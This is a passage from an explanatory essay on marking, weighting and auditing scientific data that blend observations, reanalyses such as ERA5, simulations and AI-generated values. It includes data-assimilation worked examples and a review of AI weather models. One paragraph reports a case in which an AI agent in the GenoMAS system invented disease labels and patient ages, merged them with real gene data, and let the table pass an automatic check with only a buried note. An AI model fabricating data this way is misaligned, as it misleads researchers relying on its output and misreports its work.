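# Marking, weighting and auditing scientific data that blend observation, simulation and AI output

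## What observations, simulations, reanalyses and AI-generated values are

Many scientific datasets mix instrument measurements with values that a computer model calculated for places and times where nobody took measurements. Climate science has used such mixtures for decades, mostly in the form of reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather on a regular global grid. AI systems now learn from these datasets, fill gaps in them and produce new values that look much like the existing ones.

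ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), contains a value for the air temperature two metres above the sea at a remote point in the South Pacific at noon Greenwich time on 1 February 1985. No thermometer measured it. Over land, ERA5 starts with a short forecast of surface air temperature, which meteorologists call the background, and corrects it using readings from nearby weather stations. Over sea, the analysis "simply takes the background values", according to *Low frequency variability and trends in surface air temperature and humidity* (Simmons, Hersbach and colleagues, 2021). The paper gives two reasons: temperature readings from ships had caused trouble in an earlier reanalysis, and corrections meant for coastal land had affected the neighbouring sea, notably around Norway.

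The 1985 number is a forecast, about six hours old. According to *The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020), the system starts a new short forecast at 06:00 and 18:00 each day from its latest estimate of the atmosphere. Satellite and weather balloon measurements helped to shape that estimate, so they influenced the number indirectly. For 1985, ERA5 takes its sea-surface temperatures from a gap-free Met Office product whose daily values rest on five-day windows of data. The result is probably a decent estimate of the air temperature that day, but it is not a reading. It is stored in the same field, under the same variable name, as values over Europe that dozens of stations helped to correct.

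### The basic terms

An *observation* is a value that someone infers from an instrument's response to the thing measured, usually with some correction or theory. The inference can take several steps. A satellite instrument records radiation, and a physical calculation links the radiation to temperature. Forecasters get many of their high-altitude wind values by tracking clouds from one satellite image to the next. Even a balloon's thermometer needs a correction that depends on the height of the sun. Instruments also age, fail and pick up radio interference, so ECMWF staff monitor every observing system from its first trial to its retirement, as *Behind every forecast* (Dahoui, English and colleagues, 2026) describes.

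A *model-generated value* comes from a simulation, a statistical model or an AI system, and describes a place and time at which nobody measured the quantity. An observation can also pass through an AI system. In the 1990s the US reanalysis team used a neural network to derive wind speeds over the ocean from satellite microwave data. *The NCEP/NCAR 40-Year Reanalysis Project* (Kalnay, Kanamitsu and colleagues, 1996) reports that these winds were closer to buoy measurements than those from the existing method. Those winds count as observations here because the satellite was recording radiation from that patch of sea at that moment.

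A *simulation* is a model run that follows the model's own equations, with no weather observations to correct it. ECMWF's ERA-20CM, for example, covers 1899 to 2010 and uses historical sea temperatures and greenhouse-gas levels but no daily weather reports. Such a run can have a realistic climate while its weather on any given day bears no relation to what happened.

The *background* is a much shorter simulation, a forecast over some hours that serves as the first estimate before new observations come in. Earlier observations set its starting point. Data assimilation then combines the background with the new observations according to their expected errors, and the corrected estimate is the *analysis*. The next background starts from that analysis. A *reanalysis* is a long series of such analyses of the past, all made with the same model and assimilation method. The procedure is useful because,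 as Simmons notes in *Reanalysis needs for observations and analyses of sea surface temperature*, the model carries information forward in time from earlier observations and helps to spread it to other places and variables. A balloon measurement over Chile can affect the next day's temperature estimate for a stretch of ocean downwind.

### Why weather centres began to reanalyse the past

Weather centres had been producing analyses daily for years, because every forecast needs a starting point, and researchers turned to the archive to study climate. Bengtsson and Shukla (1988), in *Integration of Space and In Situ Observations to Study Global Climate Change*, warned that it might not be suitable because the many changes of forecasting model had made it inconsistent. They proposed a new, comprehensive analysis of global observations, using a realistic physical model, to produce a homogeneous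 record.

Kalnay and colleagues open their account of the first long American reanalysis with an example of a false climate change. In the archive of the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), the air temperature just above the Pacific jumps at the point where NCEP switched to a better forecasting model, although nothing had happened to the Pacific. NCEP later said that such improvements "played havoc with climate monitoring". To avoid these jumps, the team kept the system fixed. They took the model that NCEP had put into service in January 1995, ran it on a coarser grid of about 210 km, and worked through the observations from 1957 onwards at a planned pace of one month of weather per day of computing.

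A frozen model removes only one source of false jumps, because the instruments keep changing. Kalnay and colleagues considered using only a subset of observations that stayed stable for forty years, which would give the steadiest climate. They chose instead to use everything available at each date, which would give the most accurate weather. They also planned parallel runs of at least a year without each large new observing system, so that users could see how much it had shifted the record. ERA5 uses about 17,000 observations a day in 1940 and 25 million a day in 2022, according to *The ERA5 reanalysis* (Hersbach, 2023). A value for 1940 therefore depends much more on the model than a value for last year does, even though the same system produced both.

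### ERA5, ERA6 and their users

ERA5 is the fifth generation of ECMWF's global reanalyses. It gives hourly values from January 1940 to within days of the present, on a 31 km grid, with 137 levels from the ground to a height of 80 km, by ECMWF's own description. The years 1940 to 1958 joined the public record only in March 2023, as Hersbach reported at the time. ECMWF has now begun its successor, ERA6, and the sequence so far looks like this:

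| Reanalysis | Years covered | Grid spacing | Year of the forecast model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGGE | 1979 | 208 km | 1980 |
| ERA-15 | 1979–1994 | 125 km | 1995 |
| ERA-40 | 1957–2002 | 125 km | 2001 |
| ERA-Interim | 1979–2019 | 80 km | 2006 |
| ERA5 | 1940 onwards | 31 km | 2016 |
| ERA6 (in production) | at least 1950 onwards | 14 km | 2024 |

ERA6 adds an ocean model and many old satellite records that specialists have rescued or reprocessed. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* that ECMWF expects to publish the first part, covering 2007 onwards, towards the end of 2027. They compare ERA5 and ERA6 on storm Egon, which reached Dieppe on 12 January 2017. The strongest gust is 32.7 metres per second in ERA5 and 38.7 in ERA6, while the highest measured gust was 40.6. Both reanalysis figures are model output, and the ERA5 gusts come from the short forecasts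 between analyses. A reader who took the ERA5 figure for a measurement would therefore underestimate the strongest gust by about a fifth.

Other centres, including NASA and the Japanese and Chinese weather agencies, also produce global reanalyses. Reanalyses are used well beyond research. The European Union's climate service ranks months and years with ERA5, and ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026) cites the service's finding that 2025 was Europe's third-warmest year since 1940. The same article mentions uses in forecasting and renewable energy. By 2023 ERA5 had 137,000 users, who downloaded about 100 terabytes a day. The ERA6 article by Hersbach and colleagues cites a 2024 study that conservatively estimated ERA5's marginal value to society at more than €1 billion a year.

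People want reanalysis data because it has no gaps. ERA5 gives a complete hourly history for a farmer's district with no weather station, and for our point in the Pacific.

### A blended product as ground truth

Machine learning also requires long, complete and regular records. In 2022, research groups at large technology companies, including NVIDIA, Huawei and Google DeepMind, built a first wave of AI weather models. *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (Martin and Lin, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 forecasters and meteorologists, notes that many of these teams had no meteorologist and treated weather as time-series prediction. ERA5 supplied the time series. In *Powering the AI weather revolution*, ECMWF describes ERA5 as the default training material for most of the world's leading AI weather models. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) lists the training data of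 ten well-known models, and ERA5 is the main source for all ten. Several also use other data, such as ECMWF's operational analyses, which likewise blend observations with simulation.

The training periods of all ten models include 1985. Two-metre temperature is a standard variable in such models, and those that predict it over the ocean are trained to match an older physics model's six-hour forecast.

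Testing usually relies on the same material. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scores forecasts against ERA5 as the "ground truth", while acknowledging that ERA5 only approximates the real atmosphere and has errors. Scoring against analyses from ECMWF's forecasting system gave broadly consistent results. This is somewhat reassuring, but it would be more so if the two references came from different families of models. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, requires the AI part of each entry to be trained only on ERA5 and then scores the output against ERA5. It acknowledges that observations poorly constrain some of the relevant values, including rainfall and certain climate trends. Where ERA5 is wrong, an AI model can score better by repeating the error than by coming closer to the real weather.

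One exception is AI-DOP, an ECMWF prototype that learns only from observations and needs neither a reanalysis nor a current analysis to start from. It now runs in real time using data from a limited subset of the available instruments (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026).

### Four ways AI now generates scientific values

The AI-DOP system is trained on measurements, but its output is model-generated, like any other forecast. How a system was built is separate from what kind of value it produces, and AI produces scientific values in at least four ways.

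One use of AI is to imitate a simulation, and a system that does this is usually called an emulator. The entries in AIMIP do the job of a physics-based model of the atmosphere. Each runs continuously from late 1978 through 2024 and produces its own weather. The last ten years were not used in training, so they test whether the imitation holds up on new years. Emulators are appealing because a trained network runs far faster than a model that solves the physical equations.

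AI can also fill the gaps between observations. AI-DOP takes 30 hours of reports from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations and predicts values on a regular grid, at about 30 km resolution in its finer version. Most cells of such a grid contain no weather station. The network extrapolates values for those cells from learned relationships between readings in different places, and on a map these values look the same as those for cells that contain a station.

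In other cases, a neural network predicts a quantity that is hard to measure. The best-known example is the shape of a protein. Working out one structure in the laboratory can take months or more, whereas AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system, predicts it from the protein's amino acid sequence in a short time. The satellite winds of the 1990s also relied on a neural network, but the satellite recorded radiation from the patch of sea in question, whereas AlphaFold can predict the structure of a protein that no instrument has ever examined.

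AI-generated values can also enter data without anyone asking for them. An AI agent, a language model that carries out a series of steps by itself, may put stand-in numbers into an analysis when the real ones are missing. *GenoMAS* (2025), which presents a team of agents for analysing gene data, includes an example. An agent studying heart disease could not read the patients' clinical records in one dataset. It assigned 40% of the samples to the disease group at random, made up ages between 40 and 80, and joined these values to the real gene measurements. The resulting table passed an automatic check and was stored as usable. The agent left a note that the clinical data were synthetic, but someone would have had to read it to know.

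An emulator's output is an estimate whose accuracy can be measured, while the random ages carry no information about any patient. In a column of figures, both look the same as a thermometer reading. Anyone who makes or uses such data therefore has three tasks. The first is to label each value by how it was made, so that the 1985 temperature is marked as a short forecast that no local observation corrected. The second is to weight each value by deciding how much it should count in a calculation beside values from instruments. The third is to audit the dataset against observations that were not used to make it. For the Pacific temperature, the obvious candidates are the ships' thermometer readings that ERA5's surface analysis leaves out, partly because of their known problems.

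## Combining a forecast with observations

Weather centres repeat the cycle of forecast and correction every six or twelve hours. The correction determines how much of each stored value comes from instruments and how much from the model. An example with a single thermometer shows how this works.

### One cycle with one thermometer

Suppose the short forecast, called the background, gives 12.0 °C at noon at a weather station. Such forecasts have a typical error of about 1.0 °C (all errors in this example are standard deviations). The station's thermometer reads 14.0 °C, with a typical error of 0.5 °C. That error comes partly from the instrument and partly from using a single thermometer to represent a grid square 31 km wide. The innovation, the observation minus the background, is 2.0 °C.

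The analysis moves from the background towards the thermometer by a fraction of the innovation. The fraction depends on the squares of the two errors:

weight = 1.0² / (1.0² + 0.5²) = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8

The analysis is therefore 12.0 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 13.6 °C. Its expected error is the square root of (1 − 0.8) × 1.0², or about 0.45 °C, the smallest that any weight can give. Although the forecast is twice as uncertain as the thermometer, including it slightly reduces the expected error, from 0.50 °C for the thermometer alone to 0.45 °C.

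Then the model starts again from 13.6 °C. Forecast errors in the atmosphere roughly double in a day, according to Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) in *HealDA*, a paper on machine-learned assimilation. At that rate, an error of 0.45 grows to about 0.63 in twelve hours. If the thermometer gives a second reading at midnight, its weight is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.25), or about 0.62, which is less than 0.8 because the background is now better than it was at noon. Ignoring the overnight cooling, which the model has to supply, about three fifths of the midnight analysis comes from the midnight reading, three tenths from the noon reading carried forward by the forecast, and less than a tenth from the original forecast of 12.0 °C.

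Without the thermometer reading, there is no innovation, so the analysis is the same as the forecast, 12.0 °C with an error of 1.0. The 1985 Pacific temperature is this kind of value.

### From one thermometer to the whole atmosphere

A real system estimates millions of values at once. The general form is the same calculation with lists and tables of numbers in place of single ones:

analysis = background + K × (observations − H × background)

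Here H converts the model's state into what each instrument should record. For a thermometer this is little more than interpolation between grid points. For a satellite it is a calculation of the radiation that would reach the sensor, given the model's temperature and humidity. K is the table of weights:

K = B Hᵀ (H B Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

B describes the expected errors of the background, and R describes those of the observations. With one thermometer, B is 1.0, R is 0.25 and H is 1, so K is 0.8, as before.

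Most of what the general form adds is in B, which also records how the background's errors in different places are correlated. Suppose a village some distance from the station has no thermometer, and the forecast's errors at the two places have a correlation of 0.5. If the forecast is 2.0 °C too cold at the station, it is probably too cold in the village as well. The formula raises the village's temperature by 0.5 × 0.8 × 2.0 = 0.8 °C, and the expected error there falls from 1.0 to 0.89 °C. The village's value is still model-generated, since nobody measured the temperature there, but the station's measurement has changed it. Most grid cells over land in Europe are, to some degree, adjusted in the same way by measurements made elsewhere.

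B is too large to write out in full. ECMWF's system in 2003 had around ten million unknowns, so B would have had around a hundred trillion entries. Cardinali (2013), in *Observation influence diagnostic of a data assimilation system*, puts the number of unknowns ten years later at around a billion. Weather centres therefore approximate B, and two families of methods do this while also adding features of their own.

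Four-dimensional variational assimilation, or 4D-Var, searches for the starting state whose forecast best fits all the observations in a window of, for example, twelve hours. It compares each observation with the forecast for the time the observation was taken. It also penalises starting states that differ from the background by more than the background's expected error would justify. The system repeatedly runs the forecast, measures the misfits, and runs a companion program, the adjoint, which works backwards from the misfits to the changes in the starting state that would reduce them. The model's physics can turn one kind of measurement into information about another. If satellites record a patch of moist air in one place at nine o'clock and further east at eleven, the forecast can reproduce both readings only with the right wind, so the search corrects the wind although no instrument measured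 it.

Ensemble methods account for day-to-day changes in the background's error. The centre runs several assimilations in parallel with slightly different inputs and uses their spread to estimate B for that day's weather. Near a developing storm the members differ more, so the background's expected error rises and a ship's pressure reading there gets more weight than it would on a quiet day. With few members, some correlations between distant places will appear by chance. Centres suppress these by shrinking all correlations towards zero as distance increases, which is called localisation.

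ERA5 combines variational and ensemble methods. It runs 4D-Var every twelve hours and takes its background errors from a ten-member ensemble, according to *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* (2026). The same paper reports that ECMWF's supercomputer produces six to nine days of reanalysis per day of computing. At that pace, a continuous 42-year reanalysis would take roughly five to seven years.

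### What the formula takes for granted

The weight of 0.8 is best only if the forecast and the thermometer are both right on average and 1.0 and 0.5 are the true sizes of their errors.

The first condition fails if the thermometer or the model has a constant bias. If the thermometer hangs too close to a sunny wall and always reads 0.5 °C too high, the analysis is 0.4 °C too high. If the model always runs 1.0 °C too warm, the analysis is 0.2 °C too warm at the station and 1.0 °C too warm where there are no observations. The stated error stays at 0.45 °C in both cases because the formula has no term for a constant bias. The effect is visible in ERA5. *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* notes that systematic model errors pass into a reanalysis wherever observations constrain it only weakly, and that regional studies have found persistent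 differences between ERA5 and local measurements of near-surface wind and precipitation.

Assuming the wrong error size does a different kind of damage. Suppose the thermometer's true error is 1.0 °C, but the system still assumes 0.5 °C and so keeps giving the reading a weight of 0.8. The analysis then has a true error of about 0.82 °C, compared with 0.71 °C at the correct weight of 0.5. Its stated uncertainty is also only slightly more than half the real one, which is probably the more serious problem for someone who uses that uncertainty in a further calculation.

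The formula also assumes that the errors of the forecast and the observation are uncorrelated, which fails if someone has already adjusted the observation to agree with the model. Weather centres can test the assumed error sizes against the innovations and estimate biases as they go, though both methods need their own assumptions.

### How far one observation moves the analysis

In the thermometer example, raising the reading by 1 °C raises the analysis by 0.8 °C. The observation influence is therefore 0.8, and the background's influence is the remaining 0.2. *Influence matrix diagnostic of a data assimilation system* (Cardinali et al., 2004) takes this measure from regression statistics, where analysts use it to find data points that strongly affect a fitted line. The paper shows how to estimate it for each observation in ECMWF's 4D-Var system.

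A small case with two stations makes the large one easier to understand. The readings and the forecasts all have errors of the same size. If the stations are far apart, the forecast's errors at the two places are unrelated, so each station is a separate problem with one reading and one forecast, and each reading has an influence of 1/2. If the stations are next to each other, the forecast makes practically the same error at both. Two readings and one forecast, all equally good, then provide information about nearly the same temperature, and each reading has an influence of about 1/3. Between these extremes the influence is (2 − a²) / (4 − a²), where a is the correlation between the forecast's errors at the two stations.

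If the forecast is 12.0 °C at both stations and both readings are 14.0 °C, the analysis is 13.0 °C for distant stations and 13.3 °C for neighbouring ones. Each reading has less influence at its own station when the stations are neighbours, a third instead of a half, but the analysis is closer to the readings because each station also uses its neighbour's reading.

For the system ECMWF was running in early 2003, Cardinali and colleagues calculated the influence of 1.49 million observations in one twelve-hour batch. The average was 0.15, which they describe as 15% of the influence coming from the current observations and 85% from the background.

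The 15% measures how far an observation moves the analysis at its own location. It leaves out the influence of nearby observations, which is one of two reasons why describing the analysis as 85% model and 15% measurement is too strong. For the neighbouring stations, the same calculation would assign 2/3 to the background, although raising both thermometers by a degree would raise the analysis by 2/3 of a degree.

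The other reason, which the authors stress, is that the background contains earlier observations. It is a forecast from the previous analysis, which combined the previous twelve hours of observations with a forecast that rested on the twelve hours before that. Suppose each batch contributed 15% and the model carried everything forward unchanged. After a week, or fourteen cycles, only 0.85¹⁴ of the value, about 10%, would come from the forecast that began the week. In practice the model distorts what it carries forward and adds its own errors, but the calculation shows how small contributions build up. In the paper's clearest example, ozone observations have very little influence in any one cycle but still matter, because ozone lasts long enough for the model to transport the information accurately for several days.

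The 85% is still not measurement, because the older observations reach the analysis only through the model, which alters them where its physics is wrong. The average influence also covers only locations with an observation, so it gives no direct information about the cells in between. This matters for the early decades of a reanalysis. ERA5 had few observations in 1940, and their average influence could well be high, because isolated observations count for more, even though most of the map came from the forecast.

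The 2003 figures show how uneven influence can be:

- Surface pressure readings from the dense networks of Europe and North America had an influence of about 0.2, while isolated polar stations came close to 1. A mistake at one of those stations would have gone almost undiluted into the analysis.
- Drifting buoys in the northern hemisphere averaged 0.4. There were only 3,419 buoy observations worldwide, so their share of the total information was small.
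- One family of satellite microwave sensors, AMSU-A, had an average influence below 0.1 per reading. With 641,000 readings it still supplied 22% of all the information from observations, more than any other source.

The authors warn that this ranking does not show which instruments matter most for forecasts. Their method is also approximate and tends to overestimate influence. It gave some observations an influence above 1, which is impossible in an exact calculation if the observations' errors are uncorrelated.

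Cardinali's 2013 lecture notes give a newer figure for the average influence of observations, 18% in October 2011. The background accounted for the other 82%, even though the number of observations per cycle had grown roughly tenfold. Satellites supplied about 98% of the data and 80% of the information. Both results describe ECMWF's forecasting system at the time, not ERA5, though ERA5 uses a closely related method.

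The notes also extend the two-station case to observations with correlated errors, which neighbouring satellite readings may have. If the forecast's errors have a correlation of 0.9 and the observations' errors are uncorrelated, each of two equally accurate observations has an influence of 0.37. If the observations' errors have that correlation instead, and the forecast's errors are uncorrelated, the influence is 0.63. The difference comes only from the assumptions in B and R, since the readings and their accuracy are the same in both cases.

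### Learning the correction from data

People have to specify, approximate and tune almost everything in this calculation. *GraphDOP* (2024) lists the parts of 4D-Var that need this work, including the error covariances, the conversion to instrument readings, the adjoint, and a separate bias correction for each instrument. The system it describes takes in more than 20 million observations every twelve hours. *GraphDOP* proposes having a neural network learn the whole procedure instead. As another reason to do this, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues argue in *AI-DOP* that simplified radiation calculations and the volume of satellite data leave part of the information unused, and that an AI model that learns only from reanalysis inherits that limit.

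The most radical replacement is AIFS-DOP, an observation-only model from ECMWF. *Learning from nature* (2025) explains that a classical system uses the relationships in its physical model to fill the gaps between observations. An observation-only network has to learn those relationships from the measurements. GraphDOP, an earlier ECMWF model of this design, learned to predict the next twelve hours of readings from the previous twelve. Once trained, it can predict a reading for any place and time given only the coordinates, so it can produce a complete map by predicting a reading at every point on a grid.

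ECMWF's *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis* describes how the centre used AIFS-DOP to reconstruct past weather. The prototype covers 1981 to 2022 at six-hour intervals on a grid of about 112 km, and each map uses the preceding 30 hours of observations. Once trained, the system produced all 42 years in one working day. ERA5 took years to compute, and although the comparison is not quite fair because ERA5's grid is much finer, the difference is still very large.

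The prototype reproduces the broad features of the climate, including the jet streams, the storm tracks, El Niño and La Niña, the effects of major volcanic eruptions and the long-term warming over land. Individual events such as the Great Storm of 1987 and the splitting of the Antarctic polar vortex in 2002 appear with the right large-scale structure. Its weaknesses are mostly at small scales and in places with few measurements. Its hurricanes are too weak, as expected on such a coarse grid. It also makes very dry air at the poles and in the stratosphere too humid, and its temperatures in some polar regions differ noticeably from ERA5's.

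ECMWF also tested the prototype against observations that neither AIFS-DOP's training nor ERA5 had used. For high-altitude winds, the prototype's errors were close to ERA5's when both were compared at the same resolution, which removes ERA5's advantage in fine detail. For some surface variables, its errors fell between those of ERA5 and its predecessor, ERA-Interim. That is a strong result for a first attempt that uses no physical equations. ECMWF still presents the method as a complement to ERA5 and ERA6, not a successor.

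FuXiWeather2, from a group in Shanghai, keeps the classical cycle but uses neural networks to run it. One network makes a six-hour forecast, a second corrects it with new observations, and the first starts its next forecast from the result. In *FuXiWeather2*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained both networks to match the ERA5 reanalysis as well as direct readings from weather stations, ships and balloons. ERA5 supplies complete and physically consistent maps, while the direct readings are meant to reduce the errors the networks learn from ERA5. Because ERA5 is weakest near the ground, the team gave the readings their largest weight there.

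ERA5 also enters the training data as simulated satellite observations. Several of the instruments were too new to have a long record, so the team simulated their earlier readings by applying radiation and refraction formulas to ERA5. In operation the system uses only real readings, which it also spreads to nearby empty cells by weighted averaging. A companion map assigns 1 to cells that hold a real observation and lower values to the filled ones.

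The evaluation ran from July 2023 to June 2024. Its most convincing part uses commercial radio-occultation data, which measure how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites. None of the systems in the comparison had used these data. Up to about 9 km, FuXiWeather2's analyses fitted them better than ERA5 or the operational analyses of ECMWF and the US weather service did. Higher up, it did less well in comparisons with balloon data, possibly because it takes in fewer high-altitude observations. Below about 1.5 km, all four were biased in the same direction, which scoring them against one another would have hidden.

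I would be less impressed by the paper's claim that its forecasts beat ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts on 91% of measures.

Xu and colleagues scored each system's forecasts against that system's own analyses. Gupta and colleagues found that small changes in the scoring set-up can shift apparent skill by 12 to 24 hours, and that forecasts look better when scored against a blurrier reference, which is usually the machine-learned one. On one standard measure, the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, FuXiWeather2 gives 9.75 days of useful forecast against 9.25, a 12-hour lead that is no larger than those shifts.

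HealDA, from NVIDIA and its partners, produces a global analysis directly from observations, without a background. It takes in 24 hours of observations, about ten million numbers, and produces the analysis on a grid of about 100 km in under a second on one graphics processor. Unlike AIFS-DOP, it is trained to reproduce ERA5. Gupta and colleagues kept it separate from any forecasting model so that they could start existing AI models from HealDA's analyses and from ERA5, then compare the forecasts. The forecasts started from HealDA lost less than a day of useful range compared with those started from ERA5. Errors grew at the same rate in both, so the loss came from a worse starting point.

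For the 500 hPa height, HealDA differed from ERA5 by about twice as much as ECMWF's operational analysis did. The errors were concentrated in weather patterns 1,000 km across and larger, where the network did much better on a year from its training data than on a new one. The authors suspect that it had partly memorised those patterns, since twenty years of ERA5 contain only about 7,300 days. They also accept that ERA5's quality largely limits a system trained to reproduce ERA5.

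Gaps in HealDA's input give some idea of how much a background helps. When microwave sensors dropped out of the 2022 data for weeks at a time, errors rose by 5 to 10% for most variables, with larger swings in the 500 hPa height. A classical system would have carried information forward from before the gap in its background. It is less clear whether a learned system needs one. An earlier FuXi system depended on a background for stability, while the HealDA team found that adding one improved its analyses by only about 10% and chose not to use one.

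The three systems replace these parts of the classical calculation:

| Part | ERA5 | AIFS-DOP | FuXiWeather2 | HealDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | Physical model's forecast | None; 30 hours of observations | Network's six-hour forecast | None; 24 hours of observations |
| Weights | Calculated from B and R | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Link between readings and weather (H) | Interpolation and physical formulas | Learned | Learned | Learned |
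| Training target | Not applicable | Observations | ERA5 and direct readings | ERA5 |

### Tracing a value back to its sources

In the classical calculation, B, R and H are explicit, though approximate. An analyst can trace a reading's weight of 0.2 to the assumed errors that produced it. A network has no separate B or R to inspect. HealDA also outputs a single map without an expected error, so it has no counterpart to the 0.45 °C in the thermometer example. Dividing influence between observations and background has no meaning for AIFS-DOP or HealDA, because neither uses a background.

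Some tracing is still possible, and in one respect it is easier than before, because neural network software automatically calculates how an output responds to each input, as the adjoint does in 4D-Var. In *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) used this to find which satellite readings affected GraphDOP's twelve-hour temperature forecast for Kerguelen, a remote island in the Southern Ocean. The readings with the most effect lay to the west, where the wind comes from. Early in training there had been no clear pattern.

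They also estimated how much each type of observation raised or lowered the forecast error. Most types lowered it, but two microwave channels that mix signals from the surface and the air raised it. For temperatures around Antarctica, balloon readings contributed slightly more than satellites to the one-day forecast, but satellites contributed far more to the four-day forecast.

The authors point out a weakness in this method. GraphDOP runs a few tenths of a degree too cold over northern Canada, so readings there that are colder than the forecast tend to be rated harmful and warmer ones helpful, whatever the quality of the thermometers. An analyst who removed the "harmful" stations would be discarding evidence because of the model's bias.

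The response to an input also shows only how today's readings changed today's map, not which training data shaped the network's way of responding. FuXiWeather2's training used ERA5 in three ways: as the 37 years of data for forecast training, as a target for the corrections, and as the source of the simulated satellite readings. No one can determine how much of a given temperature comes from ERA5 and how much from the station readings that were supposed to correct it. *The convergence of machine learning and data assimilation in Earth system science* (Arcucci, Healy and colleagues, 2026) lists consistency and reproducibility among the open problems of such hybrid systems.

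The most direct way to check an observation's influence is to leave it out and see what changes. This is now quick for the input, since an analyst can delete a station from HealDA's 24 hours of data and get a new global map within a second. Removing the station's influence from the training data requires retraining the network on ERA5, which had already assimilated data from many of the same stations.

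## Deciding whether a blended value counts as data

Climate researchers often call reanalysis values "observations" and use them that way. They have tested climate models against reanalyses, searched them for the effects of greenhouse gases and, in a 2013 study, used one to check the thermometer record of global warming. Other scientists, including the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt, have warned against equating reanalyses with real observations. In *Reanalyses and Observations*, Parker (2016), a philosopher of science, asks how the two are supposed to differ. Scientists test predictions against data, so the answer affects whether they can use a reanalysis value to show that a model is wrong or must first test the value itself as a prediction.

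### Four possible differences

Parker finds that being calculated doesn't really distinguish a reanalysis value from an observation, because many observations also need a calculation. Wind carries some rain past a rain gauge, so meteorologists may correct the measured amount with an equation that accounts for wind speed and precipitation type. They sometimes calculate relative humidity from the air pressure and the readings of two thermometers, one of which has a wet cloth around its bulb. Evaporation cools the wet thermometer more in drier air, and a partly theoretical formula converts the temperature difference into a humidity. If the dry thermometer reads 20 °C and the wet one 15 °C at normal pressure, the calculated relative humidity is about 59%.

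Another suggested difference is that reanalyses rely on forecasts. They do use equations that connect one time with another, whereas the wind correction uses the wind speed during the rain and the humidity formula uses readings from a single moment. Parker thinks this matters only if the forecasts are less accurate, because an equation that connects different times can be just as accurate as one that does not.

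A more technical suggestion is that a reanalysis differs from an observation in the kind of problem it solves. A reanalysis solves an ill-posed inverse problem, which means it works back from effects to causes using evidence that fits more than one answer. It has to estimate far more values than there are observations, so many different states of the atmosphere would match the observations. The forecast supplies the missing information as a first guess, which a thermometer reading doesn't need. Parker accepts this difference in many cases, but points out that some datasets that everyone calls observational solve nearly the same problem. GISTEMP and CRUTEM4, two records of surface temperature, estimate grid values from stations that can be quite far away, on the assumption that temperature varies smoothly. Weather forecasters prefer data assimilation to this kind of interpolation because the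 forecast also carries information from earlier observations.

For Parker, the important difference is that people often know much less about the errors of a reanalysis than about those of an instrument. A thermometer manufacturer compares its instruments with an accurate standard, adjusts them, and can then tell buyers that readings will be within, say, 0.15 °C of the truth about 95% of the time. Nobody can calibrate a reanalysis this way, because there is no accurate standard for the state of the whole atmosphere. Observations from special field campaigns provide an independent check, unlike those used in the reanalysis, but they cover few variables and short periods. A centre can also hold back some of its observations for testing, but then it must either leave them out of the reanalysis or add them afterwards and publish a different reanalysis from the one it tested.

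The alternative is to correct each source of error separately, as meteorologists do when they adjust rain gauge readings for wind. For a reanalysis, this means correcting errors in old observations that have few surviving notes on how they were made, forecast errors that change with the weather, and errors that arise where the assimilation method's assumptions fail.

The Twentieth Century Reanalysis, which covers 1871 to 2011, was one of the few reanalyses that came with uncertainty estimates. Its developers compared its land temperatures with those from thermometers it had not used. The two records agreed rather well, but because both had stated uncertainties, the developers could also check whether the differences fell within them. The differences were too large, and the developers concluded that both records probably understated their uncertainty, the reanalysis especially.

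Parker acknowledges that many observations also lack well-founded error estimates, and that reanalysis temperatures are typically quite accurate in regions with many stations. Some things have improved since 2016. For example, the ten-member ensemble behind ERA5 gives a spread for its values, although the spread does not reveal a model bias that all ten members share.

The argument is convincing if users need only accuracy, but some also need independence. A climate model and a reanalysis may share assumptions, and can then agree because they make the same mistakes. According to the report on the research grant behind Parker's essay, reproduced in the database Grantome, testing climate models against reanalyses is not viciously circular but may make the models look better than they are. The reanalysis's reliance on a forecast therefore matters for this use, even if the reanalysis is fairly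 accurate.

### The error depends on the question

In *Comments on “Reanalyses and Observations”*, the atmospheric and ocean scientists Hoffman, Privé and Bourassa (2017) agree that researchers must understand the errors in their data, but they do not find it useful to treat all geophysical data as the same kind of thing. They compare a measurement to a fossil. A retrieval, such as a temperature calculated from satellite radiation, is like a museum skeleton with some bones reconstructed. An analysis is like a computer animation of the living dinosaur, based partly on fossils and partly on simulated physics.

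A satellite wind value describes an area about 25 km across, while a ship measures the wind at one point. To compare the two fairly, researchers average the ship's readings over time, using a longer period when the wind is light. Differences in scale like this often cause more error than everything else combined.

Which value is more accurate can depend on whether it is used to estimate the temperature at one spot or the average over a grid square. In the earlier example, the thermometer had an expected error of 0.5 °C as an estimate for its grid square, and the analysis had one of 0.45 °C. Suppose the thermometer is accurate to 0.2 °C for the air around it, and the rest of its error comes from the difference between that spot and the average for the square. The analysis is then the better estimate for the square, but the thermometer is better for the spot, with an error of 0.20 °C against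 0.27 °C.

Hoffman and colleagues have doubts about Parker's proposal that every reanalysis should come with uncertainty estimates, because a single published figure could mislead users into thinking it is valid for every purpose. A wind farm developer, for example, may need to know the uncertainty of the wind's energy over a certain volume of air and how the energy at different sites varies together. The developer can calculate both from a full ensemble, but not from a standard deviation for each grid point alone.

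They also list studies in which reanalyses missed whole phenomena. Reanalyses detected only about half of the observed polar lows, which are small, hurricane-like storms in the far north. In one study of winds at sea, reanalyses overestimated light winds and underestimated strong ones. Parker replied to the comment, and Hoffman and colleagues say in their acknowledgements that they agree with her on almost everything in the exchange. The remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis, with Hoffman and colleagues stressing that the types of data differ and Parker stressing that users cannot tell how accurate a value is from its type.

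### Seven ways in which models enter data

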